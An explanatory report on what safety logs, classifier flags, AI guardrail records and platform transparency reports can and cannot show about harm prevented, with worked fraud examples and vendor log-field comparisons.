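# What Safety Logs and Transparency Reports Show About Harm Prevented

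## Detection, warning, blocking and prevention

Safety telemetry consists of the records a deployed computer system keeps of what its safeguards detected and did, and the dashboards and reports people build from them. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop or reduce harm, such as a spam filter, a warning about a suspicious link, a chatbot's refusal or an account ban. Corporate security teams collect these records from firewalls and antivirus software, online platforms from content moderation, and AI companies from the filters around their models. Businesses that build products on another company's model also hold some of these records, because they often decide what happens after the supplier's filter flags a request.

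Most people who rely on the figures never see the underlying records. Boards read summaries, auditors and regulators receive reports and samples, and the public gets the transparency report, a periodic publication of a company's enforcement figures. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, makes such reports compulsory. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) under that law. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It is hard to judge from published figures like this how much harm was averted, mostly because people use "detection", "warning", "blocking" and "prevention" as if they meant the same thing.

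### One request, from attempt to outcome

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot to write text messages that appear to come from a bank's fraud department and tell customers to move their savings to a "safe" account.

When someone attempting fraud sends a request, the company's servers record the text, the time and the account, but not the person's intention. No one can tell from this record alone that the request was attempted fraud, because a bank employee preparing a staff training exercise might type the same words.

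A classifier is a program trained to sort content into categories. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the company's guide to the free classifier it offers developers, lists thirteen categories, and the classifier gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for each. Fraud has no category of its own. The nearest is "illicit", which covers advice or instruction on committing illicit acts. A score of 0.81 in that category expresses the classifier's confidence that the text belongs there, but doesn't measure how likely anyone is to lose money.

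The flag comes next and is either true or false. In OpenAI's tool, the flag changes nothing by itself. The model "still generates normally", and the company tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. If the developer streams the reply, showing words as the model produces them, the scores arrive only after the reply is complete, and by then the user may have copied the messages. Even a proper refusal may trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* has separate fields for "detected" and "filtered", partly because customers can set some filters to record a match and let the content through.

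If the developer's software does respond, it might show a notice that impersonating a bank is a crime and leave the text box open, or the model might decline to write the messages. Either response leaves a usable record only if someone has built a way to record it. OpenAI's moderation result contains the flag, the categories, the scores and the type of input, but no field for whether the model complied. That information has to come from the text of the reply or the developer's own log. The supplier can therefore have the scores while only the developer knows what the user saw.

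The records are patchy from this point on. If the user rewords the request on the same account, the log will record it. He may instead turn to another company's chatbot, write the messages by hand, or give up, and the first company can't tell which, because in each case it sees no further requests. It can't safely assume that he gave up. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes large scam centres that very often respond to disruption by trying to start again with altered behaviour. Most of what the scammers wanted from ChatGPT was simple work such as translation, for which substitutes are easy to find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such actors may use different AI models at different points in their operations.

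Any harm happens outside the AI company's systems, and the company may learn little about it. If a customer transfers her savings to a scammer, the bank or the police may record the loss, or nobody may. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how investigators followed a lead from WhatsApp to a network of accounts, very likely in Cambodia, whose operators had already used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to their targets. OpenAI banned the accounts. It judged from the scammers' own communications that they might have dealt with hundreds of targets, but the total losses remained unknown, and it could not verify conversations that mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars. Since investigators could not establish the harm in a case they had studied closely, an automated log is unlikely to do so, and when no harm follows, there is no event to log.

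Some records also last longer than others. Under Anthropic's *Data retention policy* for its Slack app, the company deletes conversations from its systems within 30 days of a user disconnecting the account. If its classifiers flagged a prompt, the company keeps inputs and outputs for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven. As a result, it may keep evidence of what a classifier caught for years after deleting evidence of what it missed.

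### What each word requires

*Detection* means that a system or a person classified an event as harmful or suspect. A flag in the log is enough evidence of detection, but it doesn't show that the classification was correct or that anything stopped.

A *warning* is a message shown to a person who can still choose to proceed. A log entry for a sent warning does not always establish that the message appeared on the person's screen, which must be known before the event can be called a warning. Judging whether the warning worked also requires knowing what the person did next.

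A *block* means that the system refused or cut off a particular action when someone attempted it. The evidence has to show that the action did not go through, for example that the reply never reached the user or the payment never left the account. Flagging a streamed reply after the user has read it is not a block. An account ban does not fit the word well either, because it stops future requests, often after earlier ones have succeeded.

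*Prevention* means that a harm that would have happened without the safeguard did not happen. The first three words describe events, and a sufficiently good log could settle each of them. Prevention needs a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had the safeguard been absent. The philosopher Phil Dowe spelled out the conditions. According to Dowe (2009), in *Would-Cause Semantics*, an event *a* prevented an event *b* if *a* occurred, *b* did not, and there was some further event *x* such that:

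- *a* interacted causally with the process that *x* had set going, and
- if *a* had not occurred, *x* would have caused *b*.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to help a user scam a customer. The company's log can show that the chatbot refused, but somebody would have to check the customer's bank account to confirm that no money was lost. The refusal plainly affected the user's plan, so the first of the two listed conditions is not hard to accept. The second condition is that the customer would have lost money if the chatbot had complied. The log can't show this because it records only what happened, and the customer might have ignored the scam message anyway.

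Prevention is harder to establish when there is a backup. Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* uses a standard example in which Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands by, ready to throw another if she does not. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. Layered safeguards raise the same problem. If the bank's payment check would have caught the transfer, the customer keeps her money with or without the chatbot's refusal, so on Dowe's conditions the refusal prevented no loss.

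In a single case, it is reasonable to credit the refusal with saving the customer, just as Collins describes Suzy's rock as breaking the bottle. But this doesn't work for counting, because the chatbot company and the bank could each claim the same saved customer, even though she would have lost nothing if either safeguard alone had been removed.

Product names add to the confusion. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *intrusion prevention system (IPS)* as software that detects intrusions and can also "attempt to stop" them. "Prevention" in such a name describes the product's purpose, and a count of the product's actions is a count of attempts.

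### Precision, recall, prevalence and false positives

Even a claim that a system detected fraud needs checking, because classifiers flag some legitimate requests and miss some fraudulent ones. Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 requests in a day, and careful human reviewers could determine whether each one was fraudulent.

| | Seeks help with fraud | Does not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
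| Not flagged | 50 | 99,700 | 99,750 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The 100 harmless requests that the classifier flagged are *false positives*. *Precision* is the share of flagged events that were violations, here 150 of 250, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of all violations that the classifier flagged, 150 of 200, or 75%. *Prevalence* is the share of all activity that violates the rules, 200 of 100,000, or 0.2%. Platforms often calculate it over views instead of items, and they estimate it from a random sample.

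A dashboard would show the 250 flags. Lowering the score at which the classifier raises a flag might increase that number to 500 overnight. Recall would go up and precision would probably go down, but the amount of fraud would be unchanged. Traffic also affects these figures. If only 100 users sought help with fraud the next day and the classifier performed exactly as before, it would flag about 75 of them along with the usual 100 harmless requests, and precision would drop to 43%.

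OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category. This number summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall as the threshold moves, and 1 is perfect. In tests on public data from September 2024, the "illicit" category scored 0.747 and sexual content scored 0.950. The measure depends on how common violations are in the test set, so neither figure applies to live traffic, where violations are usually much rarer.

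Some cells of the table are also harder to fill than others. Reviewers can estimate precision from a sample of the 250 flagged requests. To estimate recall, they must find the 50 misses among the 99,750 unflagged requests, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would contain an average of 0.5 misses.

### Activity counts and judged measures

The resulting figures are of two kinds, activity counts and judged measures. Activity counts are totals of what a system did, such as items flagged, posts removed or accounts banned. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, from the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the trade body for content moderation staff, says these counts are appealing because they are cheap, need no extra review and convey large-scale effort to the public. Judged measures, such as precision, recall and prevalence, require a person to decide whether the system was right.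 TSPA places prevalence among the metrics closest to the real goals of moderation but calls it expensive, because reviewers spend their time on random content and remove almost none of it.

Counts of detections, warnings and blocks, however large, don't show how much harm was prevented. They include false positives, which a classifier can't distinguish from its correct flags. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled within a quarter, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of it, the system might have improved, or it might have begun removing innocent posts. The number of appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some removals were wrongful. Appeals can't show how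 many, because people differ in how readily they appeal.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's bans. Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026 and the company reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals and fewer than four for every thousand bans. Neither ratio is an error rate, because, as TSPA points out, a low rate of reversals may mean that the decisions were good or that users had stopped appealing. The ban total also includes bans for breaching Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on supported regions, so it is not a count of dangerous users.

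Companies have been slow to publish measures of moderation accuracy such as precision and recall. Davy recounts that experts commissioned by Facebook asked for both in 2019, but the first global precision figure came six years later, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The Digital Services Act requires almost no such measures. Davy finds one exception, a requirement for "indicators of accuracy" of automated moderation, and considers what companies have supplied under it essentially meaningless.

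Meta's newer figures are a real improvement. Meta's *Precision* explains that reviewers label samples of content the company has acted on, sometimes with two reviewers per item and a third to break ties. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that around 91% of actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, so by the company's own estimate eight or nine of every hundred were mistakes. The average can hide differences between types of violation, because Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but fewer than ten million pieces of violence and incitement. For this reason, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume*, the company estimates errors for each type separately before adding them up. The 2026 overview gives no recall figure, so it doesn't show what share of violating content Meta caught.

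Meta reports prevalence, but this measure is limited as evidence about safeguards. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta attributes the rise to world events. If outside events can raise prevalence, they can also lower it, so a fall would not by itself show that the safeguards had improved.

Some platforms try to estimate what would have happened without moderation. TSPA describes two ways to estimate how many views a removed post would have had. Forecasting from past data gives volatile results, while rerunning the ranking software as if no moderation had taken place is more accurate but complex and expensive. Views are a fair proxy for harm when the harm comes from many people seeing something, as with spam, but a poor one for fraud, where a message to a single customer can be enough to cause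 harm.

Judged measures also use the company's own rules to define a correct decision. The chatbot's refusal to write the bank messages was correct under any sensible policy, but it raises the company's precision by the same amount whether the user gave up or got the messages from another chatbot ten minutes later.

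## Why a count of blocked events is not a count of harms prevented

Because prevention is counterfactual, measuring it means comparing the harm from each attempt with and without the safeguard. Adding up the differences gives the total:

Harm prevented = Σᵢ (harm from attempt *i* without the safeguard − harm from attempt *i* with it)

An attempt here means everything one person does toward one harmful aim. A fraudster who rewords his request three times and then goes to another chatbot has made one attempt, not five. The sum includes attempts that the safeguard missed, which usually add nothing to it, and attempts that the safeguard deterred people from making.

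For any one attempt, we can observe the loss with the safeguard on or the loss with it off, but not both. In the bank customer's case, the log couldn't record a loss that never happened. If the safeguard had been off, nobody could have observed her loss with it on. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. They get around it by comparing averages. For example, a company can switch the safeguard off for a small random group, called a holdback, and compare that group's average loss with the average for people who still have the safeguard. But an average doesn't identify the people whom the safeguard saved.

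A safeguard can also increase harm. Scott (2025) gives the example of official password advice in *Counting the Costs*, a report on cybersecurity metrics for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. NIST used to recommend that people mix letters, numbers and symbols in their passwords and change them often. Users rotated between similar passwords, and attackers compiled lists of the predictable ones, such as those ending in "123!", which made accounts easier to break into. A company's count of rejected weak passwords could have kept rising throughout this period.

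### From 10,000 flags to 540 harms

Suppose a chatbot company's dashboard shows 10,000 fraud flags in a month. The percentages below are invented, but an actual estimate would need a figure for each step.

| Step | Share that remains | Number |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags on the dashboard | | 10,000 |
| Genuine attempts at fraud (precision) | 60% | 6,000 |
| Attempts that the system blocked | 60% | 3,600 |
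| People who did not succeed on a later try | 50% | 1,800 |
| Attempts that would have led to harm | 30% | 540 |

The safeguard prevented 540 harms, about one for every nineteen flags. Whether that is a lot depends on how much harm there would have been without it. If the classifier's recall is 75%, the 6,000 genuine attempts it flagged came from a total of 8,000. Without the safeguard, 30% of those 8,000, or 2,400, would have led to harm. The safeguard therefore prevented 22.5% of those harms, and the other 1,860 happened.

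A shorter way to get the same percentage is to multiply recall, the share blocked and the share who don't succeed later (0.75 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.225). Precision does not affect the result. If the company halved its false positives, it would spare 2,000 harmless requests and the dashboard count would fall to 8,000, but it would prevent the same amount of fraud.

The calculation assumes that each flag is a separate attempt, that flagged attempts go ahead normally unless the system blocks them, that a later success does as much harm as the original would have, and that the safeguard deterred nobody. The 30% has to account for other protections, such as the bank's payment check.

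Applying the same 30% to everyone is probably the weakest assumption. People who try again after a block are likely to be more determined than those who give up, and may well be more dangerous. Suppose half of the 1,800 who eventually succeeded would cause harm, but only a tenth of the 1,800 who gave up would have done so. The average is still 30%, but the safeguard has prevented only 180 harms, or 7.5% of the total.

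The company is unlikely to know how many people succeed later or how many attempts lead to harm. Varying these two factors, with everything else as before, gives very different results:

| Blocked people who succeed later | Harms prevented if 3% of attempts lead to harm | Harms prevented if 30% do | Share of potential harm prevented |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 86 | 864 | 36% |
| 50% | 54 | 540 | 22.5% |
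| 80% | 22 | 216 | 9% |

The dashboard shows 10,000 in all six cases. Retries reduce both the number and the share of harms prevented. A lower harm rate reduces only the number, because there was less harm to prevent.

### How the count and the harm come apart

Attackers can greatly increase a count without putting anyone in much more danger. Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook had removed 2.2 billion fake accounts in one quarter, up from 1.2 billion the quarter before. The site then had 2.38 billion monthly active users. Facebook attributed the rise to automated attacks. AP's *Facebook Removes 3B Fake Accounts, But How Many Missed?* (2019) noted that Facebook had not said how many it missed, though the company estimated that 5% of its active accounts were fake.

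Schultz (2019), then Facebook's head of analytics, wrote in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* that the number of fake accounts removed was "very skewed by simplistic attacks". A spammer might try to create a million accounts from one internet address, and all million would count toward the total even if Facebook removed them within minutes. Schultz argued that if Facebook immediately removed a hundred million such accounts, "we haven't prevented any harm to our users", because nobody would have seen them.

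He is right to distrust the count, but his reason doesn't quite work. Nobody saw the accounts because Facebook removed them, and some would probably have sent spam if it hadn't. A better objection is that a spammer can keep replacing accounts for almost nothing, as fast as Facebook removes them. Without removals, the spammer might have needed only a few hundred. At most, Facebook prevented the harm of one spam campaign, however many accounts the spammer made.

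The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a chatbot user keeps rewording a request. If each of the 3,600 blocked people in the example had triggered two more blocks before giving up or succeeding, the dashboard would have shown 7,200 more flags with no change in harm.

Retries also help explain why a safeguard can protect individual accounts very well but an organisation less well. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies of security measures, including multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. In a study of Microsoft accounts, multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven measures across organisations, it was associated with the smallest reduction in insurance claims. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations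 may apply it inconsistently or face more capable attackers, and they warn that Marsh's simple comparison may mislead. Scott adds that attackers can avoid the protection entirely if enough unsecured accounts remain. An organisation can therefore block malicious logins to some accounts and still be compromised through others.

An attacker may also move to a different victim. If a fraudster gives up on one bank's customers and defrauds another's, the first bank has protected its own customers, but the total harm is unchanged. Scott describes this uncertainty for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The US government and its allies stepped up their operations against ransomware gangs, yet Microsoft's measurements appeared to show attacks nearly tripling. Without those operations, attacks might have quadrupled. The gangs might instead have bought new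 servers and turned to victims with weaker defenses, or the operations might have stopped some attacks but too few to justify the cost. Scott concludes that the available data can't show which of these possibilities is correct.

Some blocks come too late to prevent much harm. Security companies sell lists of "indicators of compromise", technical traces of an attack such as the address of a server, which customers use to detect or block it. Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (*Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, 2025) matched the lists of two leading providers against records of network traffic from up to 150 days before and after publication. Attackers had already abandoned most of the listed resources by the time the indicators came out. For one provider, publication came 30 days after activity peaked. An old indicator can still help a company discover a past break-in, but blocking an abandoned server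 prevents very little harm. Similarly, removing a post prevents little harm if most of its audience has already seen it.

Finally, the dashboard omits the 2,000 genuine attempts that the classifier missed. Computer intrusions can stay hidden for months. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) explains that an incident enters a database only after someone has detected, reported and recorded it, and cites an IBM survey in which detecting a data breach took more than 200 days on average. Scott calls these cases "silent failures". A thief who copies data leaves the original in place, so the victim may notice nothing. Attackers began distributing malicious updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network management program, in late March 2020, and no one discovered the campaign until December.

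### Why a rising count is ambiguous

Suppose the chatbot company's dashboard shows 12,000 flags the following month. At least three different changes could produce that figure:

| | Genuine attempts | Genuine flags | False positives | Harms prevented | Harms that still happen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First month | 8,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 540 | 1,860 |
| Better classifier, with 90% recall | 8,000 | 7,200 | 4,800 | 648 | 1,752 |
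| A fifth more traffic of every kind | 9,600 | 7,200 | 4,800 | 648 | 2,232 |
| Looser threshold that catches no extra fraud | 8,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 540 | 1,860 |

The better classifier lets less harm through. With more traffic, 372 more harms happen than in the first month, although the safeguard also prevents more. The looser threshold adds 2,000 false positives and catches no extra fraud. This is an extreme case, since a looser threshold would normally catch some.

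Reviewing a sample of the flags would show whether the threshold had been loosened, because precision would have fallen from 60% to 50%. It would not show whether the classifier had improved or traffic had increased, since 7,200 of the 12,000 flags would be correct in both cases. To tell those two apart, the company needs to sample unflagged traffic and estimate how much it missed.

Dividing the count by total traffic helps somewhat. Geer's *For Good Measure* recommends a 2015 paper in which Eric Jardine argued that cyberspace seems to be getting more dangerous because people fail to adjust their figures for its growth. In the example, flags per request would stay level if all traffic grew by a fifth. But they would rise if only fraudulent traffic grew, just as they would if the classifier improved. The most useful denominator would be the number of genuine fraud attempts, which the company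 doesn't know.

### Prevention that leaves no record

Counts can also understate what a safeguard achieves. Facebook's total of removed accounts left out those it had stopped people from creating. Schultz said the company blocked whole ranges of internet addresses from reaching the site, so it could not know how many sign-ups it had prevented, though he estimated millions a day. If Facebook had blocked more spammers at this stage, its published total would have fallen, but its users would have been at least as well protected.

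Deterrence leaves even less evidence. Someone who expects a ban and never sends the request doesn't appear in any log. Suppose that 10,000 people would have attempted fraud without the chatbot's safeguard, and that the safeguard deterred 2,000 of them. If 30% of attempts would have led to harm, deterrence prevented 600 harms, more than the 540 that blocking prevented. Together, deterrence and blocking prevented 1,140 of 3,000 potential harms, or 38%. An empty log could mean either that the safeguard deterred everyone or that it had stopped working.

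A single enforcement action can also prevent many harms. The scam network that OpenAI traced to Cambodia may have dealt with hundreds of targets, so the number of accounts banned could be far smaller than the number of people protected.

A company can therefore reasonably object that its counts leave out some of its best work. But it can't work out the missing amount from the same logs, and people who avoid one service may use another. Claims about deterrence need their own evidence. US officials have argued that publishing threat intelligence hinders attackers by forcing them to develop new tools and servers. Bouwman and colleagues found that publication explained little of the variation in attackers' activity, which counts against that argument. But their result concerns published indicators, and bans or prosecutions may deter people more effectively.

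### Why better detection can make an organisation look less safe

If two hospitals each suffer 100 intrusions a year, and one detects 20 while the other detects 80, the second will record four times as many incidents. Yet it is probably safer, because its staff can respond to far more of them. Scott makes a similar point about counts of software vulnerabilities, which reflect both how badly designed the software is and how well people have searched it for flaws.

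Comparisons between organisations can also mislead. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's 2021 review of research on cyber risk, showed how simple statistics can make it seem that spending more on security or installing updates leads to more break-ins. They traced these spurious results to differences in threat (roughly, how hard attackers try) and exposure (roughly, how much attackers have to aim at). When researchers took both into account, security helped to explain which organisations attackers compromised, especially if the researchers measured security in several ways.

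Ranking industries by number of attacks would give a misleading picture of how well banks protect themselves. Woods and Seymour note that financial firms suffer frequent attacks despite investing in the best protections, because attackers target them more. *The drivers of cyber risk*, a study of more than 100,000 cyber events, found that the financial sector faced more attacks but had lower average costs, and attributed the lower costs to greater investment in security.

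Timing also matters, because many firms buy security products after an attack. Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to correct for this in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, using a compulsory government survey of Israeli firms. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents. The researchers then used whether each firm had fully implemented a 2017 government security directive. Firms that had done so had probably added precautions before the year studied, so those precautions were less likely to be a response to that year's attacks.

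After this correction, and with controls for how attractive each firm was to attackers, the relationship reversed. For the riskiest large firms, adopting six basic precautions, such as prompt updates and two-factor authentication, cut the estimated probability of an incident from 80% to 42%. This estimate is reliable only if the directive affected incidents solely through the precautions in the survey. The estimated reduction is too large if the firms that followed the directive were also more careful in ways the survey didn't measure, and may be too small if they were better at noticing attacks.

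Even this study measures incidents rather than harm. Firms reported whether they had needed to handle an attack, and failed attempts counted along with successful breaches. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an attack reported any harm, possibly because firms find the costs hard to estimate. As a result, the researchers could not examine whether the precautions reduced harm.

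## What logs and dashboards record

The calculation that began with 10,000 fraud flags depended on the company knowing how many of them led to a block. The company can know this only if its products record what they did about each event and its dashboard keeps that information. Vendors define each field in these records in their published technical documentation, and the definitions often differ from what the name of a field or chart suggests.

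### Action and disposition in security logs

A company may buy its firewall, antivirus software and email filter from three vendors, each of which uses different terms for how its product handled a threat. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives them a common log format. Splunk's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Takes Flight with v1.0 Schema Release* describes how competing vendors developed it together as an open-source project.

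The format has two fields for the outcome of an event, and Tenzir, a security data company, lists the permitted values in its documentation. The *action* field has four main values: allowed, denied, observed and modified. "Observed" means that the product noticed the activity but neither explicitly allowed nor denied it, which is common with intrusion detection. The *disposition* field is more specific and has 27 named outcomes, including these:

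| Disposition | What the product did | Matching action |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Denied access or blocked the action | Denied |
| Quarantined | Moved a suspicious file to a safe location | Denied |
| Rejected | Turned down a submission, such as a badly completed form | Denied |
| Detected | Found suspicious activity and did nothing further | Observed |
| Alert | Sent a notification about a threat but didn't block it | Observed |
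| Captcha | Made the user solve a puzzle to show that they were human | Modified |
| No action | Nothing | Allowed |
| Delayed | Postponed an operation, for example until a restart | Allowed or modified |

Suppose a company's products record 1,000 events in a week: 300 blocked, 100 rejected, 350 detected, 200 alerts and 50 captchas. The products denied the 400 blocked and rejected events, though the 100 rejected ones may have been badly completed forms. They took no steps to stop the 550 detected events and alerts. The 50 captchas stopped only users who didn't solve the puzzle. A dashboard that merges the two fields might still show "1,000 threats handled".

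If the dashboard kept only the action field, it would show 400 denials but not that 100 of them were rejections. If it kept only the disposition, readers couldn't always tell which action was taken, because some dispositions fit more than one. For example, antivirus software that needs a restart to finish removing a malicious file might record "delayed", which doesn't show whether the file could still run. A separate alert flag doesn't show this either, because a product can set it both for events it blocked and for events it let through.

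Totals can also omit corrections. If a product quarantines a file on Monday and an analyst restores it on Tuesday because it was harmless, the log may contain one "quarantined" event and one "restored" event, but a chart of quarantined files would still count that file.

The format has changed, which makes old and new records harder to compare. According to Tenzir, the security profile in version 1.0 required a disposition and had no action field. The newer profile has both fields but only recommends them, so a product can leave them out. Elastic's *Amazon Security Lake* keeps wording from between those versions, which says that dispositions correspond to "allowed" or "denied" in most cases. Those two values are a poor fit for a product that only watches traffic.

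### Cisco's "would have dropped"

Network companies have long let customers test a safeguard before it can interrupt anyone's work. Cisco's *Drop Behavior in an Inline Deployment* explains how this works in the company's intrusion prevention system. When the device is installed inline, traffic passes through it, and it can drop packets, which are small units of network data. If the customer turns dropping off, the system still records an event whenever a packet matches a drop rule, but lets the packet through.

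In a passive installation the device can't affect traffic, so a rule set to "Drop and Generate Events" behaves exactly like one set to "Generate Events". That setting is therefore no evidence that the system dropped a packet. The inline result column shows whether the system dropped the packet or "would have dropped" it.

The label "would have dropped" describes what the safeguard would have done to a packet if someone had switched it on, not what would have happened to the victim without it. Because this safeguard did not block the packet, investigators can examine the target computer and find out whether harm followed. If it rarely did, dropping similar packets would probably have prevented little. Investigators can't do this check for packets that the system actually dropped.

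Cisco documents an exception in which its system marks an intrusion event "Dropped" even though the intrusion policy is in detection mode. This happens when a separate file policy that blocks malware gives a packet a "block" verdict and an intrusion rule later matches the same packet. A manager who counted dropped intrusion events would credit the intrusion policy with a block it was not set up to make, and adding the file policy's own blocks would count the packet twice. The exception also covers packets with a "pending" verdict. "Dropped" is weaker evidence of a block for those packets, because the file policy had apparently not finished deciding.

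Cisco later changed the labels. Up to version 7.1.0 of its management software, rules that block, drop or reject traffic all produced "Dropped" or "Would have dropped", according to Cisco's *Rule action logging*. From version 7.2.0, the label matches the rule's action, such as "Block" or "Would block" and "Reject" or "Would reject". But a new manager connected to an older device keeps most of the old labels. Searching a mixed network for "Dropped" will therefore miss blocks on the newer devices, and the count of "Dropped" events could fall after an upgrade even if the traffic hasn't changed.

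### Detect-only modes in AI guardrails

AI companies and cloud providers sell similar filters, usually called guardrails, for the prompts users send to a model and the responses it returns. Many have a detect-only mode, which records a match but lets the text through.

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes three settings for guardrails in Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers AI models. A guardrail can block content, mask personal details by replacing them with tags such as {NAME}, or only detect content. AWS gives a sample detect-mode record for violent content that contains `detected: true` and `action: NONE`. The guardrail's confidence was low, but the customer had set the filter strength to high, which makes it respond even to low-confidence matches. Anyone who counted only the `detected` field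 would report this as violent content caught, even though the guardrail had low confidence in the match and took no action.

AWS also offers an interface that, much like OpenAI's moderation classifier, never blocks content itself. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that the interface returns a score for each check and leaves any action to the customer's software, so only the customer's log can record a block.

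Microsoft's Azure service has separate "detected" and "filtered" fields, and their values can differ. In Microsoft's sample record, code in the model's reply matched public code on GitHub, but the user still received the reply. Records for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm have no "detected" field. They give a severity level and whether the system filtered the text, so a mild match that went through appears as "low" and "filtered: false". Microsoft now calls the two possible responses "Annotate" and "Annotate and block". Customers can choose annotate-only for models but not for agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with other software.

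The names of the strength settings are confusing too. On Bedrock, "high" makes the filter block the most, while on Azure it makes the filter flag only content of high severity. Microsoft describes this Azure setting as the "most restrictive" in a table, although the definitions beside it show that the setting flags the least. A company that truthfully reported "all filters set to high" could therefore be using the strictest setting or the loosest, depending on the service.

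Google's Model Armor has an "inspect only" mode and an "inspect and block" mode. The first detects requests that fall below a company's minimum standards but doesn't block them, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor floor settings*. Google Cloud's code reference lists blocking as the default.

How a customer connects to Model Armor also matters. Some connections place it directly in the path of the traffic. Through the REST interface, a general method for one program to call another over the web, it works as a detector that, according to Google Cloud, mainly reports violations "rather than actively preventing them". Yet the same page lists "inspect and block" as available through REST. The most likely explanation, based on Google Cloud's newer guide, is that the customer's application receives the result and decides what to do with it.

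The result is easy to misread. In Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*, a customer sends an unsafe prompt with the command `sanitizeUserPrompt` and gets back `MATCH_FOUND` and `SUCCESS`. Google Cloud uses "success" to mean that all the filters ran, not that Model Armor cleaned the prompt. "Partial" means that some filters failed or didn't run, so a "no match" result is then poor evidence that the prompt was harmless. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide to a tool for testing AI systems, cautions that its tests of the returned signal "do not prove whether an inspect-only policy blocked the request".

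Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* describes two ways to run its firewall for websites and applications. Log mode has three broad rules, which cover personal information, unsafe topics and prompt injection (text meant to override a model's instructions). With the action set to "Log", the firewall stores the full request in encrypted form and lets it through. In production mode, customers can write their own, more precise rules and block requests, but the log no longer contains the text of the prompt. Reviewers who want to estimate what share of those blocks were correct would need another record of what users wrote.

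The two modes can run together, but Cloudflare applies the customer's own rules first, so a request those rules block never reaches the log-mode rules. If a company turned on blocking and kept counting log-mode matches, the count would probably fall even if attackers sent just as many prompts.

### What the summary figures count

Most people see totals, which may count calls to a service, individual messages or separate checks. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* defines the totals for Bedrock, and Microsoft and Google Cloud define theirs in the guides to their monitoring tools. Netskope's *AI Guardrails Dashboard* covers a product that companies use to monitor employees' use of AI applications, and Future AGI's *Review guardrail activity* covers a product for developers.

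| Product | Name of the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | InvocationsIntervened | Calls in which the guardrail intervened |
| Azure | Harmful Volume Detected | Calls classified as harmful, whether or not the filter blocked them |
| Azure | Blocked Volume | Calls that the filter rejected |
| Model Armor | Interactions flagged | Prompts and responses that violated a policy |
| Model Armor | Interactions blocked | Prompts and responses blocked in "inspect and block" mode |
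| Netskope | Total Prompt/Response Detected | Distinct prompts and responses flagged |
| Netskope | Total Blocked | Distinct prompts and responses blocked |
| Netskope | Allowed (Monitored) | Distinct prompts and responses flagged but let through |
| Future AGI | Blocked | Checks that blocked, so one request can count twice |

Bedrock can record an "intervention" on a harmless message. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "Hi, my name is Zaid. Which car brand is reliable?" The record contains `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` whether the guardrail replaces the name with a tag and lets the question through, or blocks the question because the customer has banned the topic of cars. In another example, the guardrail intervenes because someone asks how to invest for retirement. The number of interventions is therefore not a count of attacks,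 though the customer may have good reasons for all of these rules.

Customers can break down the Bedrock total by type of policy, which would separate banned topics from harmful content. It wouldn't separate blocking from masking, because the sensitive information policy can do either. The listed metrics also don't include a total for content that a guardrail detected but let through, so a customer in detect mode would presumably see no interventions, however many matches the guardrail made.

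Another Bedrock metric, TotalFindings, counts the results of a feature that checks a model's answers against formal rules. According to Redpanda, a data software company, this feature never blocks anything. AWS's *apply_guardrail* lists "valid" as one possible finding, so a large total could partly consist of answers that passed.

Azure separates detected calls from blocked ones, but some of its descriptions are unclear. Microsoft defines "Total Volume Sent For Safety Check" as calls "detected by content filter", though the name suggests all calls the filter examined. The difference matters to anyone who uses the figure as the denominator of a block rate. Another metric, "Blocked Calls", counts calls that exceeded a usage limit, not calls blocked for their content, and Microsoft tells customers not to use it for Azure OpenAI.

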